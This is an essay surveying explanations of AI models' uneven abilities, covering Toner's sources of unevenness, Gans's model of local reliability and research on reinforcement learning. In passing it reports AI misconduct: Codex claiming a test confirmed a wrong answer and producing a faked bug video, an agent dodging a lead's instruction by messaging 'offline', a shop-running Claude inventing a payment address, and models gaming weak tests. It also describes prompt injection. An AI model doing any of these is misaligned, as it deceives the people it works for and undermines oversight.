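Another objection is that if developers have to fix models' skills one by one, they may be scaling up the wrong thing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host argued to Amodei that a model that could learn as humans do would not need training environments built specially for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. Amodei granted there was "a genuine puzzle here" but said "it may not matter". He could be right if training on enough separate tasks also makes models better at tasks they have never practised.

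### What the view predicts

If jaggedness is going away, a model's weak areas should improve faster than its strong ones. Clock-reading scores rose quickly, but ClockBench had already made that weakness public. Percentages can also mislead, since a skill that starts at 95% has only five points left to gain. A fairer test would pick the weak and strong areas before anyone saw the new model's results, and use a scale without a ceiling.

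A new model should also fail fewer tasks, and mostly ones that the old model failed too. Suppose the old model fails 30 tasks out of 100 and the new one fails 15. If all 15 are among the 30, gaps have closed and no new ones have opened. If the old model could do 12 of the 15, the boundary has moved, and people who had learned where the old model failed won't expect those 12 failures. The new model scores 85% in both cases, so researchers have to compare the two models task by task.

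Cotra and Narayanan agreed that a harder test is whether training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, makes AI better at messy real tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan expects the need to learn from real-world use to limit the speed of AI progress, and he said such transfer would be strong evidence against his position. The question was still open in 2026. After reviewing that year's evidence of faster progress, the podcast host Rob Wiblin listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Without such transfer, developers would have to find and fix each weak spot separately, including those in work nobody has yet tried to give to AI.

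## The view that the gaps will last

Helen Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In her October 2025 talk, she accepted that AI models keep getting better but suggested that they may stay bad at important things. One of her examples was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its employees, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up.

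Toner thinks that uneven AI could be very disruptive in the short run, and she was not predicting slow progress. She criticizes people who extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way. She studied chemical engineering, and compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out, but for a long time the box is full of hot and cold swirls. With AI, the order in which abilities arrive, and the delays between them, affect who has power and who can manage the change.

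### Toner's sources of unevenness

Some results are much easier to check than others. Verifiable rewards work for maths and code, but nobody has a good one for business strategy. Toner's more everyday example is planning a child's summer. A parent has to fit together day camps and sleepaway camps, compare reviews, and find out where the child's friends are going. This isn't intellectually demanding, but the result would be hard to score automatically. The resulting weakness is in the model itself, so it will show up wherever anyone uses the model for that kind of work.

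Toner's second reason is that some work depends on knowledge that people can't easily put into text. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once. But a colleague of Toner's spends nearly all her time managing CSET's finances inside Georgetown's systems. She has to use several awkward web portals and read guidance from different places, some of it out of date. When something doesn't work, she has to know who can approve an exception, whether to email or phone them, and how to stay on good enough terms that they will help. Toner suspects that anyone who built an AI system for this job would have to build another one for the next university.

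This gap comes mostly from the situation in which the model is used. Even a far more intelligent model could not identify who at Georgetown grants exceptions until somebody told it. The university could narrow the gap by writing more down. The model is also part of the problem, because one that learned on the job, as a new employee does, could narrow the gap too.

The third reason is that in some settings people will try to make AI fail. A shop that puts an agent on the open web has to deal with hackers and dishonest customers, and an army has an enemy who wants to interfere, while a scientist who uses AI for research has no such adversary. One common attack is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read. The vulnerability is in the model, but it matters more in some settings than others, so the same model can be good enough for a laboratory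 and too risky for a bank.

The last reason is that some work is physical, including work that looks as if a person could do it remotely. An event planner can do most of the job on a computer, but probably does it better after walking around the venue and getting to know the suppliers. Some materials research suits robots, because a machine can mix a compound and measure its properties, but Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite work, and building another. He once had an adviser with 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience, who could in theory have helped him over a video call. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without any of that experience doing as well.

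Toner includes relationships under the same heading. AI can already build a relationship with one person by text, but she expects a long delay before it can manage a video call full of people with different goals and keep their trust for years, as an experienced executive can. Here too the gap is partly in the model, which has to recognize how people are reacting, and partly in the situation, because suppliers and colleagues may want to deal with a person.

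Benchmarks mostly measure the model, because their tasks usually come with the necessary context written out and involve no attacker or office politics. A rising score is therefore good evidence against the first of Toner's reasons but weak evidence against the others. An organisation can also sometimes close a gap by changing how it works, without waiting for a better model. Toner expects this to favour new firms, which have fewer old procedures to change.

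### The claim that models generalise worse than people

Some researchers think the gaps start with how models learn. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases they haven't practised.

Sutskever's example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first. He found it hard to reconcile this with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

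Sutskever suggested that developers want good scores when they release a model, so they take inspiration from the tests when choosing what to include in reinforcement learning. If the model also generalises poorly, this training improves its scores more than its everyday work. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first.

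Melanie Mitchell, who quotes Sutskever in The Yale Review, describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems from a widely used benchmark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of those five. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. This is evidence that those models had learned something narrower than how to solve word problems, though the experiment is from 2025 and current models may well do better.

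Mitchell attributes the gaps to how models learn, not just to which tasks they are trained on. People learn by being curious and intervening in the world, and they care about the results, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. If she is right, part of the problem will remain even with more training tasks. Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thinks the field has to return to research on new methods.

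There is now some evidence that the gaps may not last. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report, from the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, that the model became much better at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Sutskever could still be right, because his claim is about how much practice models need compared with people. A teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a model has, and still avoids mistakes that models make. But an employer doesn't care how much practice a model needed if it can do the work.

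### How Mollick's account of the gaps changed

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", has publicly tested new models for years, and his list of their weaknesses has changed a lot. In April 2025 he suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to find out where the models worked.

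In December 2025, Ethan Mollick wrote on One Useful Thing that the main gap was memory. He contrasted it with reading, maths, general knowledge and reasoning, which a group of scientists had found to be improving rapidly. He thought memory might prove harder to solve than researchers expected.

Simple errors were still easy to find that winter. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A company called Opper put the question once to each of 53 models, and 42 recommended walking, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. The next month, Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* plotted quickly rising scores on four hard tests and still called AI jagged.

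In November, after trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, he changed his description of the jaggedness. He wrote that it was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe. He judged that Fable 5.2 had "almost" reached AGI, which he defined for this essay as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

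### What Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to do

Mollick (2026) describes several trials in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He first asked for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that one prompt, Fable made a video entirely in code, and he thought the video was at the level of a human expert. He then asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to use the lights and knob, then wrote six games that worked at the first attempt.

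Mollick's third request was for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this plan at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

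Mollick stopped the trial before launch because he worried the business would take people's money without giving them something good in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and he didn't know whether Fable could handle sales and marketing. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. The trial is therefore evidence that Fable can plan a business, but hardly any evidence about whether it can run one.

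The gaps in taste were clearest when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The course had about 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick wanted a fun version that would teach people about poetry. Fable researched, wrote and designed a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and had other agents criticise the text and check its claims against the sources. Mollick and some other AI models looked for major errors and found none. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months.

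But the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point out each one. He wasn't sure how much of this came from a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

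These trials are one expert's impressions. Mollick chose the tasks, mostly judged the results himself, and did not compare them with people's work on the same tasks. They would be weak evidence alone, but Anthropic found something similar in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's report of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work is. An academic had a comparable experience with the earlier Fable 5. *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*, from The Future of Being Human, describes how he got a research paper he considered nearly ready to submit, but only after almost two days of detailed feedback and checking.

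### AI among groups of people

Three weeks after the Fable essay, Mollick (2026) described a weakness much closer to Toner's list. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, he writes that AI models remain "very jagged" in how they work with groups. They are quite good at understanding what one person wants, but much worse at knowing who gets to decide something or seeing that a reasonable piece of information could start a fight between colleagues.

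His evidence comes partly from his own team's use of Claude and partly from a five-month study at Google, in which researchers added an AI agent to more than 20 working teams. The agent had the same access as a human colleague and could act on its own initiative. It got a lot of useful work done, but it also contacted senior people about minor problems. When someone casually asked how a poster was going, it shared a link to the draft before the person making the poster was ready to show it. After an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking to get that kind of feedback "offline".

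Some of the trouble comes from how firms use these systems. Mollick says his own team doesn't know what Claude's role is, and that Claude takes orders from everyone. New employees would also do badly without a clear job or manager, although most would probably know not to share someone else's draft.

### Uneven progress can still be fast and dangerous

People who expect the gaps to last often expect rapid progress too. In his 2026 book *Co-Existence*, quoted in Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*, Mollick writes that "much stronger AIs are coming". Sutskever expects AI to spread through the economy and people to feel its effects very strongly. In late 2024, Second Thoughts predicted in *The Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* that AI would always have uneven capabilities. It suggested that things might settle down if AI progress stalled,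 but did not expect that to happen soon, if ever.

An uneven model can also be dangerous. In the biological-risk tests in which Anthropic found those failures of judgment, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz also reports that no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model's poor judgment may partly explain the low scores, but relying on that would be unwise because the people using the model can supply some judgment themselves.

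Toner applies this to plans to use good AI against bad AI, for example to defend against biological attacks or to automate safety research. People could wait for better models if all abilities improved together, but if progress is uneven, the defensive abilities might arrive late, so she thinks people should work hard on them now.

### Whether these gaps will close like the earlier ones

The obvious objection is that gaps like these have tended to close within a year or two. Toner's own talk included a picture puzzle in which leading models from 2024 struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. In December 2025 Mollick wrote that hallucinations kept AI out of work that requires complete accuracy, but within a year he no longer thought they were the main problem. The economist Alex Imas told The Indian Express that people are surprised by how much AI can do "every time there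 is a major new release". The gaps in taste and judgment may close too.

In his December 2025 answer, Mollick agrees that gaps close, sometimes suddenly, but argues that each advance "leaves yet more edges" where people are needed. He uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. AI had been able to summarise a book for a slide deck for more than a year, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and they came out dull. Slides improved at once when Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a picture. But a consultant also has to get many people to agree, and to work out unwritten rules about what a client needs.

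This is a fair description of the past few years but a weak forecast. Someone who looks hard enough will probably always find something that AI does badly, and the new gaps may matter less than the old ones. Gaps named in advance are a better test, and Toner's list is now more than a year old. The results with robots suggest that the physical gap has narrowed. Google's study suggests that relationships and unwritten context still cause trouble, and the weaknesses in taste and judgment are in work that is hard to check, as she would have expected. That counts in her favour, but the objection allows a year or two for the gaps to close, so a year is too short to refute it.

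The gaps that depend on the situation seem the most likely to last, because AI developers can't close them alone. A better model doesn't change a university's guidance or stop people from attacking a bank. Gaps in taste and judgment are harder to predict, since developers are working on them and nobody has a good measure of how fast they are shrinking. Mollick seems less sure than he was. In December 2025 he expected jaggedness to remain a big part of AI. In his November essay, which Downes (2026) quotes, he calls this phase exciting and wonders, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

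## The view that the real trouble is not knowing where the gaps are

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* that every technology is good at some things and bad at others. He says the difficulty with AI is that "we don't know which is which", and he doesn't think the unevenness is a problem in itself.

A user needs to know the AI's local reliability, the chance that it is right on the particular task at hand, but usually gets an average, such as a benchmark score. Chatbot warnings are no more specific. ChatGPT shows the same fine print, "Check important info", under every answer, and Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, wonders how he is supposed to know which info is important.

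### A line of tasks

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out the harm from not knowing where the gaps are. He places every task at a position x on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one right answer, a number Y(x). The right answer moves up and down at random along the line, as a Brownian motion, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers are likely to differ.

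The AI has the right answer at certain points on the line. There are on average λ (lambda) of these known points per unit of length, so the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/λ. Gans scatters the points at random, which leaves some close together and others far apart. When a task falls between two known points, the AI interpolates, taking its guess from the straight line between the two known answers. No other guess would do better on average, given the answers the AI has.

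How wrong the guess is likely to be depends on where the task lies. If the nearest known points are at distances a and b on either side, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

This is zero at a known point and highest in the middle of a gap. Halfway across a gap of length 1, it is 0.25, and halfway across a gap of length 4, it is 1. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

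The user gains 1 − σ²(x)/q from relying on the AI and 0 from doing without it, where σ²(x) is the answer's expected error and q is the amount of error the user can tolerate. The tolerance q is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A perfect answer is worth 1, an answer with an expected error of q is worth 0, and anything worse does harm.

A "blind" user knows the average quality of the AI but not where the known points are, and therefore has to decide about all tasks at once. The average error over all tasks comes to 1/(3λ), so the blind user should adopt the AI if

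q ≥ 1/(3λ)

For example, with one known point per unit of length, the user should adopt if q is at least one third. Gans also writes the condition as R ≥ 1, where R = 3λq is the user's tolerance divided by the average error.

### Why users meet the wide gaps

The average error is twice what the average gap would suggest, because a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres.

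The effect is stronger when the known points fall at random. Suppose the average gap is 1. Because the points fall independently of one another and of the task, the distance from a random task to the nearest known point on each side averages 1, so the gap around the task averages 2. This matches Gans's result of 1/λ for the average gap and 2/λ for the average gap around a random task. One sixth of 2/λ gives the 1/(3λ) in the adoption rule. Doubling the number of known points halves both averages, so their ratio is still 2.

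The ratio for any pattern of gaps is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. It is 1 for evenly spaced points and 1.36 for the bridge, and a few enormous gaps can raise it far above 2.

This could mislead a firm that chooses AI by benchmark scores. If the known points are random, a benchmark that takes one task from each gap, wide or narrow, shows only half the error that the staff will meet. A firm that bought the AI as soon as it broke even on the benchmark would need twice as many known points before its staff broke even too.

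All of this assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line, which is doubtful. If someone's work takes them over the short spans nine times out of ten, the spans they cross average 2.6 metres, and the AI is better for them than the plain average suggests. Common tasks probably do tend to be well covered, since more people have written about them and more customers complain when the AI gets them wrong. For a firm with unusual work, the AI may be worse than the average suggests. Gans's later paper on the same idea, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), allows for uneven use and finds that an organisation does worse than the benchmark exactly when the tasks it uses the AI for most are the ones the AI handles worst. Gans recommends that developers publish scores by type of task, so that each organisation can weight them by its own work. A firm should therefore check whether the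 wide-gap effect applies to its own tasks before it discounts a benchmark score.

### Better models or better information

In the model, scaling up an AI means adding known points. Performance doesn't get worse on any task, and the average error halves when the number of points doubles. The gaps stay just as uneven relative to their average size, so AI can improve steadily and stay jagged. But users still benefit from the smaller errors.

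The alternative is to tell users how reliable the AI is on each task. Gans considers a user who can see σ²(x) before deciding, and who relies on the AI only when the error is no higher than q. He calls this perfect calibration. His formulas give the following gains per task, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1:

| Number of known points | R | Gain for a blind user | Gain for a user who sees local reliability | Share of tasks that user gives to the AI |
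|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of break-even | 0.5 | 0 (doesn't adopt) | 0.18 | 35% |
| Break-even | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Twice break-even | 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Four times break-even | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

At break-even, users gain nothing from the AI if they can't see how reliable it is on a given task, but with that information they get about a third of the value of perfect answers from the same AI. This is the best argument for Gans's view, and it suggests that developers who work only on average performance are missing an easy improvement.

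The rest of the table supports his view less. Once the number of known points is twice what a blind user needs, perfect information adds only about 0.05 per task, and at four times it adds almost nothing. People who expect better AI to make jaggedness unimportant could use his own model to argue for that. People who think the gaps themselves are the problem could cite the top row, where information helps but the user still has to do 65% of the tasks without AI.

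Gans's view holds up better if people use AI for higher-stakes work as it improves. If the number of known points doubles but users move on to work where they can tolerate only half as much error, R stays the same, and so does the value of knowing where the gaps are. This seems likely, since people who trust AI with an email will try it on a contract. The Straits Times adds that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, so the problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. It describes a scheme from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* sorts work by how easy it is to automate and how easy it is to verify, and calls work that is easy to automate but hard to verify the "runaway risk zone".

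The table also assumes that an error twice as large does twice the harm. In medicine or engineering, one very large error can do more damage than many small ones. When Gans adds a term for this extra harm, users with high stakes can be right to choose an AI with a worse average and fewer extreme failures. A developer who wanted those users' business would work on the widest gaps. Adding a known point in the middle of a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so splitting a gap of 8 reduces it 16 times as much as splitting a gap of 2. A benchmark that counts every gap equally would score both improvements the same.

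Extra reasoning is another way to deal with wide gaps. Gans treats it as a second estimate of the answer, which is imperfect and takes time or money, but keeps the error below a fixed limit however wide the gap is. Users who know where the AI is weak can save extra reasoning for those tasks, while users who don't know have to use it on every task or on none.

### Signals of confidence

Real systems could approximate perfect calibration by giving a probability that an answer is right, declining to answer when that probability is low, or passing the task to a person. Gans also considers a signal with random noise. As the noise decreases, the user's gains approach those of someone who knows where all the gaps are, while a signal that is all noise doesn't help the user find them.

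A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy and still not help the user find its errors. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every task and is right on 80% of them. The user can't tell from this which tasks to check. A more useful model would report 99% on some tasks and 30% on others, and get about 99% of the first group and 30% of the second right.

Gans's model also makes this signal look easier to provide than it probably is. The AI in it has a list of known points, so it could calculate its expected error exactly and lacks only a way to show it to the user. A language model has no such list. Its knowledge is spread over billions of weights, so a developer has to estimate its reliability from indirect evidence, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question several times.

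### Learning where the AI works

Without a good signal, users have to learn from experience. Gans models this as mapping the AI's reliability. The user tries a task, checks the result, and assumes that similar tasks will go about as well. A systematic tester would always try the task they were least sure about.

For that tester, Gans derives a bound on how much uncertainty can remain in the least familiar part of the map. After t checks, and leaving out constants, it is

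(noise in each check) × γₜ ÷ t

where γₜ (gamma) is the most that t checks could teach anyone about the map. If tasks differ in only a few ways, γₜ grows slowly and the uncertainty soon becomes small. Someone who uses AI to fill in one standard form could learn its weak spots in an afternoon. If tasks differ in many ways, γₜ grows almost as fast as t, and even a great deal of testing may leave large blanks.

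Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", which is a little misleading. The formula gives a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees that a careful tester will learn at least that fast, but it doesn't rule out learning faster. His claim that learning is slow in open-ended work is plausible, though more because that work is varied than because of the theorem.

Most people don't test AI systematically, and those with a lot to lose have good reason not to. They give the AI only the tasks they already think are safe. Gans shows that this leads to an "abstention trap". If a new version improves at tasks these users avoid, and their usual tasks are too different to reveal the improvement, they never find out and don't benefit from it.

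Even very experienced users don't know everything an AI can do. In *The Overhang* (One Useful Thing, September 2026), Ethan Mollick writes that he asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his book without saying how to make it. Until it used Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, he didn't know it could. Setting a goal and leaving the method to the AI is one way to discover such abilities. In 2024, Mollick also suggested keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and trying them again whenever a new model comes out (quoted in Willison, 2024).

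In analyzing the trap, Gans assumes that updates never make the AI worse at anything, so users with outdated knowledge of its gaps are at worst too cautious. Real updates can also introduce failures, which makes outdated knowledge dangerous. Either way, users have to keep relearning where the gaps are. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding from Galapagos Island*, argues that people who start using AI some months late are not that many months behind, because so much of what early users learned is already obsolete.

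### How realistic the assumptions are

Tasks differ in subject, length, format, language and much else, so they don't really lie on a line. Gans shows that the wide-gap effect still holds in more dimensions, where gaps become sparse regions and a random task is still more likely to land in a large one. But the factor of 2 may not hold, and it becomes much harder to learn where the gaps are.

*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) presents a model with many dimensions in which workers know where an AI tool helps. They use it wherever it raises their output after accounting for the time spent supervising it. This often means using it for part of their work, and near the point where the tool becomes worthwhile, a small improvement in it leads to a large increase in use. In Gans's model, the user can't see where the gaps are and gives the AI either everything or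 nothing. Real workers are probably somewhere in between, since they have a rough idea of where the AI helps but still get some bad surprises.

An AI's knowledge also isn't scattered at random. There is an enormous amount of text about popular programming languages and hardly any about one university's finance portals. Gans acknowledges that this uneven coverage would leave some regions hard even for much larger models, but it could also make the gaps easier to find. Users have to discover random failures one by one, whereas a few bad answers are enough to learn that an AI fails at reading clocks. The worst gaps for users are those that don't match any category they would recognise, like the brand case that misled BCG's consultants.

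Those consultants could have checked GPT-4's answer against the interviews, and most still chose the right brand. A user who can't check at all is an extreme case, and programmers are often far from it because they can run the code. But coding isn't representative of everything AI does, as Gans points out in The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, because feedback is much easier to get. His basic model accounts for easy checking only through a higher q. In an extension, workers can pay to find out the AI's local reliability before they rely on it. At break-even this is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.34 per task, and at twice break-even only if it costs less than about 0.05.

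But checks can fail too. Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After some obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and made a convincing video of the bug appearing. A less suspicious user would have accepted the video, but Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial setup designed to fake the bug. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver.

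### What would count against this view

If users quickly learn which tasks a model gets wrong, not knowing where the gaps are is only a brief stage in getting used to a new tool. Researchers could test this by giving people who have used a model for a few weeks a set of new tasks and asking them to predict which ones it will get wrong. The predictions would also have to hold up after the next release. It would also count against the view if models reported their uncertainty accurately, with more uncertainty on the tasks where they fail.

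Either result would show that the trouble is going away, but Gans could still have been right about what it was. Better evidence against his diagnosis would be users who know exactly where an AI fails and still get little out of it, perhaps because everything else depends on the task it can't do.

In September 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed confining AI to safe domains. Gans (2026) objected in October, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, that this would stop experimentation. He thinks people can learn to manage AI's distortions because they have learned to manage one another's. The comparison is a bit generous to AI, because AI systems change every few months, much faster than people do.

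## What in training makes models uneven

How long a gap lasts depends on its cause. If a model does a task badly because it wasn't trained on it, developers can add that training. If the cause is how models learn, fixing one failure may not help with the next. Researchers have begun to test such explanations by training models, but mostly small ones, because few people outside the big companies can afford to train large ones. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that something can cause unevenness than of how much unevenness it explains in the leading systems.

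### Practice on tasks that a computer can mark

In the 1980s, a good guide to which jobs computers would take over was whether someone could write down the rules, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. Karpathy's *Verifiability* argues that the better guide for trained models is whether a computer can check the result, because then the model can practise. To practise, a model must be able to start afresh on each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. A programming exercise meets all three conditions, but deciding where to open a bakery meets none, since each attempt takes years and the town can't be returned to its earlier state. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, this kind of practice became a major stage of training only in 2025.

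In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two mid-sized open models this way. At each step the model received 512 maths problems and wrote 16 answers to each. An automatic check scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Over 200 steps each model wrote about 1.6 million answers.

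The check covers only the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists maths, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. It warns that a model may find answers that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak software tests.

Training a model on maths improves its maths, but its jaggedness depends on how far the improvement spreads to other tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clean test of this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from either an automatic check or a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which replies people prefer. The table also includes General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting model on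 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% |

The conversation score is how often an AI judge prefers the model's reply to a reference model's, after adjusting for length.

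Training on maths problems also improved programming, although the problems contained almost no code. It improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat requests did. General-Reasoner was trained on 46 times as many prompts but got about the same conversation score, so more training of the same kind did not close the gap.

The copy trained on chat requests doesn't fit Karpathy's account well, though. It was never trained against correct answers, yet it scored within a point of the automatically checked copy on these maths and code benchmarks, and fell behind mainly on harder competition problems and a second code benchmark. Much of the ability was probably there already. Before training, the larger Qwen3-8B scored only 32.9% on the code benchmark, well below the smaller model, and after training on 5,000 maths problems it scored 87.2%. The larger model is unlikely to have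 started with less programming ability, or to have gained so much of it from maths.

The conversation scores are also somewhat suspect, because a copy trained to get high ratings from one AI may simply be good at getting them from another. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained copy still led the maths-trained one, but by 13 points instead of 31.

The side effects of training are hard to predict outside maths and code. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and Gemma, one of Google's open models, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

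Their explanation is that this training mostly changes which strategy a model chooses. They asked the Qwen model 240 questions, 16 times each, before and after training, and sorted the answers by method, such as searching through every case or reducing the problem to a formula. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a method that the untrained model had not used in its 16 attempts at that question, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

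Cheng and colleagues also derive a formula for how a change of strategy carries over to a task the model hasn't practised. For each strategy, leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

new probability = old probability × (probability on the practised problem after training ÷ probability before)^c

where c is how much the new task resembles the practised problem in the model's internal representation. With many practised problems, there is one such factor for each.

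Suppose a model tries a shortcut on a problem half the time and an exhaustive search the other half, and practice on that problem raises the shortcut's share to 90%. On a new task with c = 0.5, the odds of using the shortcut go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the model uses it 75% of the time. If the shortcut works there, the model has improved at a task it never practised. If only the search works, the model's chance of choosing the right method falls from 50% to 25%, and users will see new failures on a task the old version could often do.

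The derivation relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the practised problems have nothing in common. It fits the mixed results, but it can't be used to predict which tasks will suffer, because nobody has a list of a real model's strategies.

Other experiments found that practice had lopsided effects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that maths practice raised the accuracy that the researchers could guarantee in every other subject they tried, while practice in other subjects did little or nothing for maths, or even harmed it. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as their maths training went on. Training models to imitate worked solutions instead seems to be even worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*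 (2025) found that models trained that way often lost other skills.

Commercial incentives favour the same subjects. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy adds that coding is worth much more to business customers, so laboratories put most of their effort there. This part of the unevenness comes from what laboratories choose to work on, and it would change if customers paid for something else.

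Scale alone probably won't remove this cause, but different rewards would remove some of it. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the conversation score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 chat prompts to 61.2% with 5,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. This is much like Amodei's account of developers finding a weakness and training it away. But a reward model learns only what people like when they read a reply. The evidence fits Toner's expectation that AI will lag on work that people can't judge by reading a reply, such as business strategy.

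### Abilities that people don't write down

Practice builds on what a model learned in pre-training, and pre-training can use only what people have recorded. A published proof, for example, shows the finished argument but usually leaves out how the author realized that the first approach was hopeless and tried another.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI is jagged because records of this kind are missing. The paper's "dark matter" is the part of human thinking that shapes behavior but is hard to infer from it. It includes noticing one's own mistakes, giving up a failing plan, learning over a lifetime and working out what other people think.

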